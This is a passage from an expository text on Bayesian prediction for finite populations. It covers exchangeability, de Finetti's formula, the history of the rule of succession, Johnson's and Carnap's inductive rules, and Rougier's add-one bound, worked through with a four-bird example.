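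To see why, take any statement F about the unexamined individuals, and let the sample contain n individuals, r of whom have the property. The counted report is true under C(n, r) different named reports. Permuting the labels within the sample turns any one of these named reports into any other and leaves F unchanged. Exchangeability therefore gives all of them the same probability, and also gives "F and this named report" the same probability for each. If R is the counted report and E is one of the named reports, then

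P(F | R) = [C(n, r) × P(F and E)] / [C(n, r) × P(E)] = P(F | E).

Assume that all five counts were equally probable beforehand. The named report leaves ABcD, with probability 1/20, and ABcd, with probability 1/30. So D has probability

(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/30) = 3/5.

The counted report leaves three descriptions in which D is black and three in which it is not, and the result is

(3/20) / (3/20 + 3/30) = 3/5.

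Statisticians call the sample count *sufficient* for predicting the unexamined individuals, meaning that once we know how many sampled individuals have the property, knowing which ones have it doesn't change the prediction. The proof works for any count prior and for any F, such as the statement that all the remaining birds are black or, in a larger population, that exactly four of them are.

Without exchangeability, learning which individuals are black can lead to a very different prediction from learning only how many are. Suppose that C and D are siblings and certain to have the same color, while A, B and the sibling pair are each black with probability 1/2, independently of one another. If the reasoner learns that A and B are black and C is not, she can be certain that D is not black. If she learns only that exactly two of A, B and C are black, the remaining possibilities are ABcd, AbCD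 and aBCD, where capital letters mark black individuals. These are equally probable and D is black in two of them, so D is black with probability 2/3.

### What the count leaves out

Even for exchangeable birds, the counted report loses information about the birds in the sample, because it omits which of A, B and C is not black. The three possibilities are equally probable, and each bird is black in two of them, so each bird has a 2/3 probability of being black.

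| Report | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are black, C is not | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 |
| Exactly two of A, B and C are black | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |

The 2/3 follows from the report and the symmetry among A, B and C, so it does not depend on the count prior, but D's 3/5 does.

The reasoner also needs to know which birds were in the sample, although she doesn't need to know which of them were black. Suppose a visitor tells her that he looked at three of the four birds, chosen without regard to color, and that two were black. He doesn't remember which three he saw. There is a 3/4 chance that D was among them, in which case it is black with probability 2/3, and a 1/4 chance that D was the bird he missed, in which case it is black with probability 3/5. So D has probability 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 0.65 of being black, as does every other bird.

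In a footnote in *Probabilism and Induction*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey mentions the difference between examined and unexamined cases. If all counts are equally probable beforehand and the reasoner learns only that m of the first n trials were successes, each of those trials has probability m/n of having been a success, and the next trial has probability (m + 1)/(n + 2) of being one. These probabilities are equal only when half of the observed trials were successes. For the birds, m = 2 and n = 3, so the probability is 2/3 for each observed bird and 3/5 for the next one.

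Jeffrey proposes a simpler way to get from a sample to a prediction. He imagines counting 21 aces in 100 tosses of a die that may be loaded, without keeping track of which tosses they were. The probabilities of an ace on those 100 tosses must add up to 21. If he considers all 101 tosses, including the next one, equally likely to be aces, each must have probability 0.21. If he instead treated every possible number of aces as equally probable beforehand and used Bayes' rule, the probability of an ace on the next toss would be 22/102, or about 0.216.

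Exchangeability at the start does not justify treating the next toss like the others once the count is known. When the reasoner learns how many of A, B and C are black, she gains information about those three that she doesn't have about D. Swapping A and D turns ABcd, which fits the reported count, into aBcD, which does not. A, B and C are still exchangeable with one another, but no longer with D.

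For D's probability of being black to always equal the fraction of black birds in the sample, she would have to be certain from the start that the birds are either all black or all not black. If A, B and C all turned out to be black, D would need probability 1, so her prior must give a count of 3 black birds probability 0. If exactly two of them were black, D would need probability 2/3. But D can be black in that case only if the count is 3, which she has ruled out, so she must rule out a count of 2 as well. If none of them were black, D would need probability 0, which rules out a count of 1.

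Jeffrey avoids this result because his argument does not use conditionalization. He considers someone who, after learning the count, still judges the examined and unexamined cases equally probable, and he shows what probability she must then give them. He leaves that judgment to her skill in recognizing similar cases and allows that a surprising observation may lead her to withdraw it.

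## How does Bayes' rule turn a sample into a prediction about the rest?

A reasoner who has a probability for each count can predict C's color in two steps. She revises those probabilities using what she saw, then works out what each count would mean for the birds she hasn't examined. A shorter calculation leaves out the count and always gives the same answer.

### From the sample to the count

Let E be the result that r particular members of a sample of n have the property and the other n − r do not. Given count k, E has probability C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior w_k and divides by P(E):

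P(K = k | E) = [w_k × C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k)] / P(E).

P(E) is the sum of the products in square brackets over all counts. It is the same for every k, so the reasoner can calculate the products first and then scale them to sum to 1. Iglesias and colleagues reduce inference about a finite population to choosing a prior for the count and updating it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose all five counts were equally probable beforehand, and A and B are black.

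| Count K | Prior | Probability of E given K | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 1 | 6/30 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 3/30 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/30 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 10/30, or 1/3, which is the probability that A and B are both black. Dividing each product by 1/3 gives the last column.

The equal priors are only an example, and other priors would give a different posterior from the same third column. When every description had prior probability 1/16, the posterior probabilities of counts 4, 3 and 2 were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

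### From the count to bird C

If the count is k, then k − r of the N − n unexamined individuals have the property. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be among those k − r, so each has the property with probability (k − r)/(N − n). The reasoner doesn't know k, so she averages this fraction over the posterior:

P(next individual has the property | E) = the sum over k of P(K = k | E) × (k − r)/(N − n).

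If the count is 2, A and B are the only black birds and C cannot be black. If it is 3, one of C and D is black, and if it is 4, both are. Hence

P(C is black | A and B are black) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1 = 3/4.

Averaging k/N instead is an easy mistake, and gives 0.1 × 2/4 + 0.3 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 4/4 = 0.875. That is the probability that a bird picked at random from all four is black, and half the time the pick would be A or B, which she already knows are black.

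The correct average is also the fraction of the unexamined individuals that she expects to have the property. *Laplace’s rule of succession* presents the expected fraction of red balls left in an urn and the probability that the next ball is red as two separate questions. For exchangeable individuals, the two quantities are equal whatever the count prior is.

### Leaving the count out

The reasoner can also divide the probability of the extended sample by the probability of the sample she has, as in the earlier formula for C. With equal count priors, A, B and C are all black with probability w_4 + w_3/4 = 1/4, so

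P(C is black | A and B are black) = (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4.

To see why the two routes always agree, look at what one count contributes to the first. Before division by P(E), the contribution is

w_k × [C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k)] × (k − r)/(N − n).

C(N − n, k − r) × (k − r)/(N − n) equals C(N − n − 1, k − r − 1), so the contribution is w_k × C(N − n − 1, k − r − 1) / C(N, k). This is w_k times the probability, given count k, of a sample with one more individual and one more positive case. Summing over k gives the probability of the extended sample, and dividing by P(E) gives the probability that the next individual is positive given E, by the second route.

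In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti gave a general formula that follows from the second route. Let s = n − r be the number of sampled individuals without the property. Let u be the prior probability that exactly r + 1 of n + 1 individuals have the property, and v the prior probability that exactly r of them do.

There are C(n + 1, r + 1) ways for r + 1 of the n + 1 individuals to have the property, all equally probable. The sample followed by a positive case is one of these, so its probability is u / C(n + 1, r + 1). Likewise, the sample followed by a negative case has probability v / C(n + 1, r). Written out in factorials, these are

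Suppose a population has n + 1 individuals and we have observed n of them, r with a trait and s without it. The whole population then contains either r + 1 individuals with the trait or r, depending on the one we haven't observed. Let u and v be the prior probabilities of these two totals. Under exchangeability, all orderings with the same total are equally likely, so the probabilities of the observed sequence followed by an individual with the trait, and of the same sequence followed by one without it, are (r + 1) × u × r! s! / (n + 1)! and (s + 1) × v × r! s! / (n + 1)!. Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two, so the probability that the remaining individual has the trait is (r + 1)u / [(r + 1)u + (s + 1)v].

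The next individual must either have the property or lack it, so the two expressions sum to P(E). Dividing the first by the sum cancels the factorials:

P(next individual has the property | E) = (r + 1)u / [(r + 1)u + (s + 1)v].

For the birds, r = 2 and s = 0. With equal count priors, the probability that all three of A, B and C are black is 1/4, and the probability that exactly two are black is also 1/4. The formula gives (3 × 1/4) / (3 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/4) = 3/4 again.

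The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds that the next individual has the property are (r + 1)/(s + 1) multiplied by u/v. The first factor comes from the sample and the second from the prior, so two people who have seen the same sample can disagree about the next individual only if they disagree about u/v. When u and v are equal, they cancel, and the probability is (r + 1)/(n + 2), the classical *rule of succession*.

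If u is much smaller than v, a run of black birds can make the next one less likely to be black. Suppose the reasoner gives count 2 a probability of 0.9 and counts 0 and 4 a probability of 0.05 each. Before she looks, C has a 0.5 probability of being black. A, B and C are all black only if the count is 4, so u = 0.05. If the count is 2, exactly two of them are black with probability 1/2, so v = 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. After seeing that A and B are black, she gives C a probability of 3u / (3u + v) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25 of being black. John Venn objected to the rule of succession with examples in which past successes make further success less likely. Zabell notes that de Finetti's version covers such cases.

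In a large population, the reasoner may find u and v easier to judge than a whole count prior. If she has examined ten of 100 individuals and found seven with the property, she only has to compare the prior probabilities that a group of eleven contains eight with the property and that it contains seven. If she thought these equally probable, the odds that the next individual has the property are 8 to 4, a probability of 2/3. If she thought eight half as probable as seven, the odds are even.

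Rougier adapts an argument by the statistician David Blackwell to extend the formula to several kinds. For each kind, the extended formula adds one to the number of that kind in the sample and multiplies the result by the prior probability of the histogram that the sample would have with one more individual of that kind. Scaling these products to sum to 1 gives the predictive probability that the next individual is of each kind.

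Suppose A is black, B is white, and C may be black, white or brown. Before seeing any of the birds, the reasoner thought two black and one white was as likely as two white and one black, and one of each color was twice as likely as either. The products of likelihood and prior for black, white and brown are then in the ratio 2 × 1 to 2 × 1 to 1 × 2, so each color has probability 1/3. Although she hasn't seen a brown bird, her prior makes brown as likely as either color she has seen.

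These calculations all fail if the sample had prior probability zero, because they would divide by zero. For example, someone who was certain that only one of the four birds was black has no posterior after seeing two black ones. Rougier advises revising the prior in light of the sample, but Bayes' rule provides no method for doing so.

### Updating one bird at a time

The reasoner may update after each bird instead of waiting until she has seen both. Suppose she starts with equal prior probabilities for each count and looks at A first. Given count k, A is black with probability k/4. If A is black, the posterior probabilities of counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

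These probabilities become her priors when she examines B. Three birds are now unexamined and k − 1 of them are black, so B is black with probability (k − 1)/3. Multiplying each prior by this probability gives 0 for count 1, 0.2 × 1/3 for count 2, 0.3 × 2/3 for count 3 and 0.4 for count 4. Scaled to sum to 1, the last three are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, as before. Using k/4 again would treat B as a draw from all four birds, including A.

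The order of observation makes no difference even when the colors are mixed. Suppose A is black and B is not:

| What she has seen so far | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is black | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A is black, then B is not | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B is not black | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is not black, then A is | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

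After one bird, the two orders lead to very different opinions about the count, but after two birds the opinions are identical. In general, each positive case multiplies the weight on count k by the number of positive cases left, and each negative case multiplies it by the number of negative cases left. Each observation also divides the weight by the number of individuals left. Over the whole sample, the product is

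[k(k − 1)...(k − r + 1)] × [(N − k)(N − k − 1)...(N − k − s + 1)] / [N(N − 1)...(N − n + 1)].

Changing the order of the observations only rearranges the factors. Their product is C(N − n, k − r) / C(N, k), the probability of the whole sample given the count, so updating in stages gives the same posterior as updating all at once.

The order in which she learns the two colors would not matter even without exchangeability, because conditionalizing on both facts eliminates the same descriptions either way. She needs exchangeability only for the separate result that it doesn't matter which of the two birds is black.

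Briggs and Zaretzki (2009), in *A new look at inference for the Hypergeometric Distribution*, use updating in stages to find predictive probabilities without adding up over all the counts, a sum they call "quite daunting" to calculate directly. For any count k that is still possible after C turns out to be black, Bayes' rule gives

P(C is black | E) = P(C is black | K = k and E) × P(K = k | E) / P(K = k | E and C is black).

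If all counts are equally likely at the start, the posterior after three black birds is 0.8 for count 4 and 0.2 for count 3. The formula gives 1 × 0.6/0.8 = 3/4 with count 4 and 1/2 × 0.3/0.2 = 3/4 with count 3, so either count alone is enough to calculate the prediction.

### Predicting several birds

After we see that A and B are black, the probability that C and D are both black is 3/4 × 4/5 = 0.6. C has a 3/4 probability of being black, and if it is, the probability that D is black rises from 3/4 to 4/5. Multiplying 3/4 by 3/4 gives 0.5625, which is too low because it ignores that C's color is evidence about D's. The answer 0.6 is also the posterior probability of count 4, since C and D are both black exactly when all four birds are.

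To find the probability that exactly t of m further individuals have the property, take any one result in which t particular ones do and the others do not. Divide the probability of the sample together with this result by the probability of the sample alone, then multiply by C(m, t), the number of such results. Briggs and Zaretzki show that, with equal count priors, every number of positive cases in a group of n individuals has the same prior probability, 1/(n + 1), however large the population. The formula then becomes

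P(t of m | r of n) = C(m, t) × [(n + 1) × C(n, r)] / [(n + m + 1) × C(n + m, r + t)].

They apply their result to a nuclear reactor with 20 welds. An inspector can test only five and finds no faults. With n = 5, m = 15 and r = t = 0, the probability that the other fifteen are all sound is 6/21, so there is a 71% chance that at least one is faulty. Any particular untested weld has a 1/7 chance of being faulty. If the fifteen welds were independent, each with this chance of a fault, the probability of at least one fault would be about 90%.

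Briggs and Zaretzki compare the 71% with the result of another common method, which assumes an unknown underlying fault rate and calculates a 66% probability that this rate exceeds one in fifteen. They present the gap as a reason to prefer predictions about observable things. The example supports them, but mainly because the two percentages measure different things. A welding process with a fault rate below one in fifteen can still produce a bad weld among fifteen.

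Two priors can also give the same prediction for one individual but different predictions for several. This happens with two of the count priors from earlier, one with 1/5 on every count and the other with 1/4 on count 0, 1/2 on count 2 and 1/4 on count 4. After A and B are observed to be black, the probability that C is black is 3/4 under both priors. But the probability that C and D are both black is 0.6 under the first prior and 0.75 under the second. The second prior allows only even counts, so C and D must have the same color.

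### Estimating the population proportion

Often the reasoner cares less about the next individual than about the population as a whole. Rougier's mayor, for instance, surveys some of the voters to estimate what proportion of the electorate is very happy with him. The survey covers part of the electorate exactly, and the rest requires prediction. If p is the predictive probability for an unexamined individual, the expected count is r + (N − n)p. Dividing by N gives

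expected proportion = (n/N) × (r/n) + (1 − n/N) × p.

The expected proportion in the whole population is the average of the observed proportion and the predictive probability, weighted by the sizes of the observed and unobserved parts. For the birds, each part is half of the total, so the expected proportion is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.875, or 3.5 black birds out of four. Averaging over the posterior gives the same number: 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.5.

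Rougier uses the expected value, 3.5 black birds, because it is the best estimate when the penalty grows with the square of the error, even though the actual count must be a whole number. If only an exactly correct count were rewarded, the best estimate would be four.

As the sample grows to include the whole population, the estimate approaches the observed proportion. When the sample is a tiny part of the population, the estimate is close to p, which may differ noticeably from the observed proportion if the sample also contains few individuals. Rougier points out that nobody would automatically conclude that a kind missing from the sample is missing from the population. He wants the mayor's chart of estimated proportions to be titled "Prediction based on a survey of size n", so that readers don't mistake it for a chart of the survey responses.

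### Seven out of ten, in a population of 100

Suppose a population has 100 members, and the number with some property was equally likely beforehand to be anything from 0 to 100. Ten members are examined, and seven have the property. Before the examination, finding eight positive cases among eleven members was as probable as finding seven among eleven, so u = v and the next member has the property with probability 8/12 = 2/3. The expected number with the property in the whole population is therefore 7 + 90 × 2/3 = 67.

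Ten observations leave considerable uncertainty around the expected count of 67. The sample rules out only counts below 7 and above 97. The most probable count is 70, which matches the proportion in the sample, but its probability is only about 3%. The expected count is lower because the posterior extends further below 70 than above it. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the expected count, is about 12.5. The probability is 0.95 that the count is between 41 and 88, and 0.89 that more than half of the population has the property.

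If the reasoner instead treated the 90 unexamined individuals as independent, each with a 2/3 chance of having the property, the standard deviation would be only about 4.5. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the composition of the population, and an error about the composition affects the predictions for all 90. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty. If she had examined 40 individuals and found 28 with the property, also seven in ten, the expected count would be about 69 and the standard deviation about 5.5.

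## Where does the rule of succession come from, and when should it be used?

De Finetti's formula reduces to the rule of succession, (r + 1)/(n + 2), when u = v, meaning that the reasoner initially considered r + 1 positive cases among n + 1 individuals as probable as r. If she gives every possible count the same prior probability, u equals v for every sample she could see, and the prediction doesn't depend on the size of the population. After she observes two birds, both black, the probability that the next one is black is 3/4, whether the island has three birds or three million.

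To see why, set one individual aside from a population of N whose N + 1 counts are equally probable. The others can contain exactly j positive cases in two ways. Either the whole population has j and the one set aside is negative, or the whole population has j + 1 and the one set aside is positive. The total probability is

1/(N + 1) × (N − j)/N + 1/(N + 1) × (j + 1)/N = 1/N.

Since j cancels, the N possible counts for the smaller group are equally probable too. For the four birds, the probability that exactly two of A, B and C are black is 1/5 × 2/4 + 1/5 × 3/4 = 1/4. If we keep setting aside individuals one at a time until n + 1 remain, each of the n + 2 possible counts for that group has probability 1/(n + 2), so u and v are equal.

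Other priors can make the population size matter a great deal. A reasoner might be sure that exactly half the birds on an island are black, and then see two black ones. The next bird cannot be black if the island has four birds, but it has a probability of 48/98, or about 0.49, of being black if the island has 100.

### Four discoveries of one rule

Laplace published his rule of succession in 1774. His model assumed an urn with infinitely many tickets, so drawing a few would not change the proportions. The Swiss mathematicians Prevost and Lhuilier studied the case of a finite number of tickets drawn without replacement. They read their memoir, *Sur les probabilités*, in Berlin in 1795 and published it in 1799.

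They treated every composition of the urn as equally probable and applied Laplace's version of Bayes' rule. After p white and q black tickets, they found that the next m tickets are all white with probability

[(p + 1)(p + 2)...(p + m)] / [(p + q + 2)(p + q + 3)...(p + q + m + 1)].

The formula does not include the number of tickets in the urn. With m = 1, it is the rule of succession. With p = 2, q = 0 and m = 2, it gives (3 × 4)/(4 × 5) = 0.6, the same value as before for C and D.

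Prevost and Lhuilier did not think that such fractions explained why people expect the sun to rise. The Marquis de Condorcet had compared that expectation to our confidence that we won't draw the one black ball among ten million white ones. In an essay accompanying their paper, they replied that the expectation is instinctive, since a child or an animal has it without calculating anything. Zabell considers this one of the earliest arguments for separating induction from probability.

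The Russian mathematician Mikhail Ostrogradskii derived the finite rule again in 1848, as did Charles Terrot, the Bishop of Edinburgh, in 1853. The philosopher Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, reached it by considering a bag of counters from which m have been drawn, all white. Later writers often credited Broad with the discovery, though Zabell notes that Broad did not claim it. In 1921 Keynes wrote that the rule did not hold for balls drawn from a finite urn, but it does hold if every composition is equally probable and the balls are drawn without replacement.

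### Why the finite and endless cases agree

The historian of mathematics Isaac Todhunter found it "remarkable" that two different hypotheses led to the same answer. Zabell's explanation is that the two hypotheses are identical for the first N cases.

In Laplace's model, every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, the trials are independent once p is given, and all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally probable. The probability of k successes in N trials is therefore

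C(N, k) × ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) dp = 1/(N + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Every number of successes is equally probable, just as every count is in the finite urn. Laplace's trials are also exchangeable. By the finite representation theorem, exchangeable probabilities for N cases depend only on the count prior, and the two models have the same one.

So the models assign the same probability to everything that can happen in those N cases, including the next one. For example, the finite model gives the description AbCD a probability of 1/20. Laplace's model gives the same sequence of three successes and one failure a probability of ∫ p³(1 − p) dp = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

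In the finite version, the reasoner assigns probabilities only to the number of black birds. This also avoids the objection, made by critics such as Keynes, to assigning probabilities to an unknown probability.

### Is ignorance a reason for equal counts?

Broad justified equal priors with the general principle that alternatives are equally probable if we know of no reason why one should hold and not another. Thomas Bayes had argued similarly. According to Zabell (1984), in *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, Bayes took complete ignorance about an event to mean that every number of occurrences in a given number of trials is equally probable.

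But the same ignorance could support other priors. A reasoner who knows nothing about the birds also has no reason to favor any of the 16 descriptions. If she makes them equally probable, C's probability stays at 1/2 whatever she sees. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, explains that Carnap rejected this assignment because it makes no use of evidence.

Someone who assigns equal probability to every count because this lets her learn is no longer relying on ignorance. Her assignment makes ABCD six times as probable as ABcd, so descriptions in which the members are alike start out more probable than mixed ones. It also makes it improbable beforehand that every member of a large population has the property.

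Some writers in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, including Francis Edgeworth and Karl Pearson, instead defended equal priors as a rough summary of experience. This defense is better, but it has to be made case by case and sometimes fails.

Laplace's own example shows how background knowledge can make the rule inappropriate. He took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days. For someone who knew only that the sun had risen on every one of those days, he put the odds that it would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1. People have ridiculed this figure ever since, usually without mentioning his next sentence, where he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons.

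The sunrises are not exchangeable either. If they were, "the sun rises tomorrow but not the day after" would have the same probability as "the sun fails to rise tomorrow but rises the day after". Zabell points out that most people find the second much less probable than the first.

Augustus De Morgan, who popularized Laplace's work in England, called an inference from bare repetition a "pure induction" and regarded its probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote both De Morgan and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who complained that the rule's caution "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". But other knowledge can also lower a probability. The reasoner who was nearly certain that exactly two of the four birds were black gave C a probability of 0.25 after seeing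 two black birds, compared with the rule's 0.75.

### More than two kinds

In 1924 Johnson extended the rule to any number of kinds. He assumed exchangeability and what he called the *combination postulate*, under which every histogram is equally probable before any observations. For four birds that may be black, white or brown, each of the 15 histograms has probability 1/15.

Suppose there are t kinds and n_i of the n observed individuals are of kind i. The combination postulate makes the prior probabilities in the earlier formula for several kinds all equal, by the same argument as for counts, so they cancel:

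P(next individual is of kind i) = (n_i + 1)/(n + t).

This is the *add-one rule*, which Laplace and De Morgan had already stated for an infinite sequence of trials. When t = 2, it is the rule of succession.

The extension removes one awkward feature of the original rule, which gives any property a probability of 1/2 before the first observation. A reasoner who thinks black, white and brown equally likely can now start with 1/3 for each. But she has to decide what the kinds are, and her predictions depend on that decision. Suppose that every bird seen so far was black:

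| Division into kinds | Before any observation | After 2 black birds | After 100 black birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not black | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Black, white, brown | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Black and ten other colors | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

The birds and the observations are the same in each row, so the probability that the next bird is black falls only because we name more possible colors.

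The rows disagree because they rest on different count priors. With three colors, one histogram has four black birds, two have three, three have two, four have one, and five have none. If the histograms are equally probable, black counts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 therefore have probabilities 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A reasoner can't make both the histograms and the counts equally probable, so the instruction to "treat all the possibilities alike" is usable only if it specifies which possibilities.

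A sample that is large compared with the number of kinds reduces the disagreement. With a small sample, the choice of kinds strongly affects the prediction, so the reasoner needs some grounds for it, such as the colors that birds of this family are known to have.

### Johnson's second postulate and Carnap's continuum

Broad reviewed Johnson's 1924 derivation and called it very good mathematics but "very bad probability". Johnson also grew dissatisfied with the combination postulate and replaced it with a weaker one in a paper published posthumously in 1932. Under the new postulate, the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on the sample size and how many of that kind the sample contains. For example, if two of five sampled birds were brown, the next bird is equally likely to be brown whether the other three were all black or included some white ones.

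The statistician I. J. Good named this the *sufficientness postulate*, choosing the odd word to avoid confusion with statistical sufficiency. If the postulate treats all kinds alike, it leads to

P(next individual is of kind i) = (n_i + k)/(n + tk),

where k is a positive number that the reasoner chooses. The add-one rule is the case k = 1.

One can think of k as a number of imaginary earlier observations of each kind. A small k makes the prediction follow the observed proportion closely, while a large one keeps it near 1/t until a lot of evidence has come in. With three colors, the probability that the next bird is black is:

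| k | After 2 black birds out of 2 | After 60 black birds out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Without knowing it, Carnap retraced Johnson's steps. In 1945 Carnap proposed a rule equivalent to the add-one rule, and in 1952 a whole family of rules, the *continuum of inductive methods*. Carnap's parameter λ is the total number of imaginary observations, tk. For a property that covers w of the t basic kinds, and that m of the n observed individuals have, the probability that the next individual has it is

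(m + λw/t)/(n + λ).

According to Kaneko, Carnap called w the "width" of the property. "Not black" covers white and brown, so its width is 2. With λ = 3, after two black birds, the probability that the next bird is not black is (0 + 2)/(2 + 3) = 2/5, and the probability that it is black is 3/5.

The population size does not appear in Carnap's continuum either. *On the robustness of the predictive distribution for sampling from finite populations* proves that predictions do not depend on the population size whenever the priors for populations of different sizes fit together in a certain way. The priors behind the continuum are Pólya–Eggenberger distributions, which meet this condition.

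### When Johnson's theorem holds

Johnson only sketched the proof. Zabell filled the gaps and extended the result to finite populations. The full theorem has these conditions:

- The individuals are exchangeable but not independent.
- Every possible sequence of kinds has positive probability.
- The sufficientness postulate holds at every sample size.
- There are at least three kinds.

There are then constants k_1, ..., k_t such that the next individual is of kind i with probability (n_i + k_i)/(n + k_1 + ... + k_t). The constants don't depend on the sample size, and are either all positive or all negative. If the reasoner treats the kinds alike, the constants are all equal.

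The central step of the proof uses the fact that the predictive probabilities sum to 1. If a black bird replaces a white one in the sample, the postulate leaves the probability of brown unchanged, so the probability of black must rise by as much as the probability of white falls. The fall depends only on the number of white birds, and the rise only on the number of black ones. The number of white birds can vary while the number of black ones stays fixed, as long as the number of brown birds changes to compensate. The rise must therefore be the same every time, so each kind's probability increases in equal steps as its number in the sample increases.

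The argument breaks down for two kinds, because there is no third kind to adjust. If the reasoner records only whether birds are black, the number of black birds in a sample of known size already determines the number of others. The postulate then adds nothing to exchangeability. Suppose she finds even counts much more probable than odd ones and gives counts 0 to 4 the probabilities 0.24, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.24. Once she has seen A, B and C, her probability that D is black is:

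| Black birds among A, B and C | P(D is black) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.98 |

Her assignment satisfies the postulate, but no choice of constants gives these numbers. To get Johnson's formula for two kinds, one has to assume that the probability changes in equal steps, as Carnap eventually did. In pure inductive logic, Paris likewise derives the continuum from Johnson's principle for languages with at least two predicates. Two predicates, such as "black" and "large", already divide the birds into four kinds.

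Negative constants arise when the reasoner knows the composition of the population. Suppose she knows that 30 birds include ten of each of three colors, so that each constant is −10. After two black birds, the next is black with probability (2 − 10)/(2 − 30) = 8/28, or about 0.29, down from 1/3, because each black bird she sees leaves fewer among the rest. Johnson assumed that observing a kind makes it more probable, which excludes this case.

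Johnson did not think that the postulate suited every problem, and Good pointed out that it discards useful information. Suppose a naturalist catches ten insects and wants the probability that the next belongs to a particular species not yet seen. If all ten belong to one species, the place may have few species. If they belong to ten different species, it probably has many, and an unseen one is more likely to turn up next. The two samples give the same probability under the postulate, because the species in question has appeared zero times in both.

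### How far off can the add-one rule be?

Rougier shows that a reasoner without a precise prior over histograms can still use the add-one rule if she can make one rough comparison.

Adding one hypothetical individual to the sample produces t extended histograms, one for each kind the individual could be. The reasoner works out how probable each histogram was before she had any data, then divides the largest probability by the smallest. Rougier calls this ratio 1 + β. If all the extended histograms were equally probable, β is 0 and the add-one rule is exact.

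In the other cases, by the *Histogram Theorem*, the total variation distance between the reasoner's exact predictions and those of the add-one rule is at most β/2. This distance is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any kind or group of kinds.

The proof starts from the exact formula, in which each kind's probability is proportional to (n_i + 1) times the prior probability of its extended histogram. The add-one rule leaves out the second factor. If that factor varies by a ratio of at most 1 + β, each exact probability is between 1/(1 + β) and 1 + β times the add-one probability. Summing the differences over all kinds and halving the total gives the bound.

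Suppose ten voters rate their mayor on a five-point scale, and the five answers receive 3, 2, 0, 5 and 0 votes. The add-one rule gives the next voter probabilities of 4/15, 3/15, 1/15, 6/15 and 1/15. The reasoner judges that none of the five extended histograms was more than 20% more probable than any other. So β is at most 0.2, and each add-one prediction must be within 10 percentage points of her exact prediction.

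The actual error is even smaller. For the fourth answer, the add-one rule gives 0.40. The exact probability is 7.2/16.2, or about 0.44, if the histogram with an extra vote for that answer is 1.2 times as probable as each of the others. It is 6/16.8, or about 0.36, if each of the others is 1.2 times as probable as that one. When β = 0.2, the error is at most about 4.6 percentage points for any sample and any number of kinds, so Rougier's bound is valid but larger than necessary.

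The theorem measures the distance from the prediction the reasoner would make if she worked out her prior in full, not how close that prediction is to the truth.

The bound is useless for some priors. If she is certain that all four birds have the same color but doesn't know which, one extended histogram has probability zero after the first bird, so β is infinite. Once she has seen that A is black, she is sure that C is black too, while the rule of succession gives C a probability of 2/3 of being black. Rougier concludes from such cases that anyone who knows the theorem and still rejects the add-one rule must have strong beliefs about the population, perhaps without having noticed them.

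Rougier also recommends the rule over reporting the observed proportions, which would give the third and fifth answers no chance. The choice makes little difference once there are at least nine observations per kind (45 voters for a five-point scale), because the two sets of predictions then differ by at most 10 percentage points.

### Thirty questions and a thousand respondents

Real surveys ask more than one question, which makes dividing respondents into kinds a practical problem. Rougier imagines 1,000 people answering 30 questions, each with five possible answers. If a kind is a complete set of answers, there are 5^30 kinds, or about 10^21. Suppose 600 respondents answer "very happy" to one of the questions, and the analyst wants the probability that the next person will too.

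One way is to apply the add-one rule to all 5^30 kinds and then add up the probabilities of the kinds that include "very happy". The rule adds one imaginary respondent for every kind, and these vastly outnumber the 1,000 real respondents, so the result is almost exactly 1/5, as it would be for any of the five answers. The second way is to ignore the other 29 questions first, which leaves five kinds. The rule then gives 601/1005, or about 0.598.

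Merging kinds preserves exchangeability, so both calculations are legitimate. Rougier expects everyone to prefer the second, and tries to explain why β must be large in the first. Rougier argues that there are so many possible sets of answers that the next person will almost certainly give one nobody has given before, so the extended histograms cannot be about equally probable.

This argument doesn't work. Even if all the extended histograms were equally probable, so that β was 0, a new set of answers would be almost certain, because nearly all the sets are new.

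A better reason is that the answers of 1,000 people give evidence about each question separately. If 600 of them answered "very happy" to one question, a new set of answers that includes "very happy" is more probable than one that doesn't. The add-one rule on 5^30 kinds gives every new set the same probability, whether it matches the majority on every question or on none. Anyone who thinks such matches matter has a large β.

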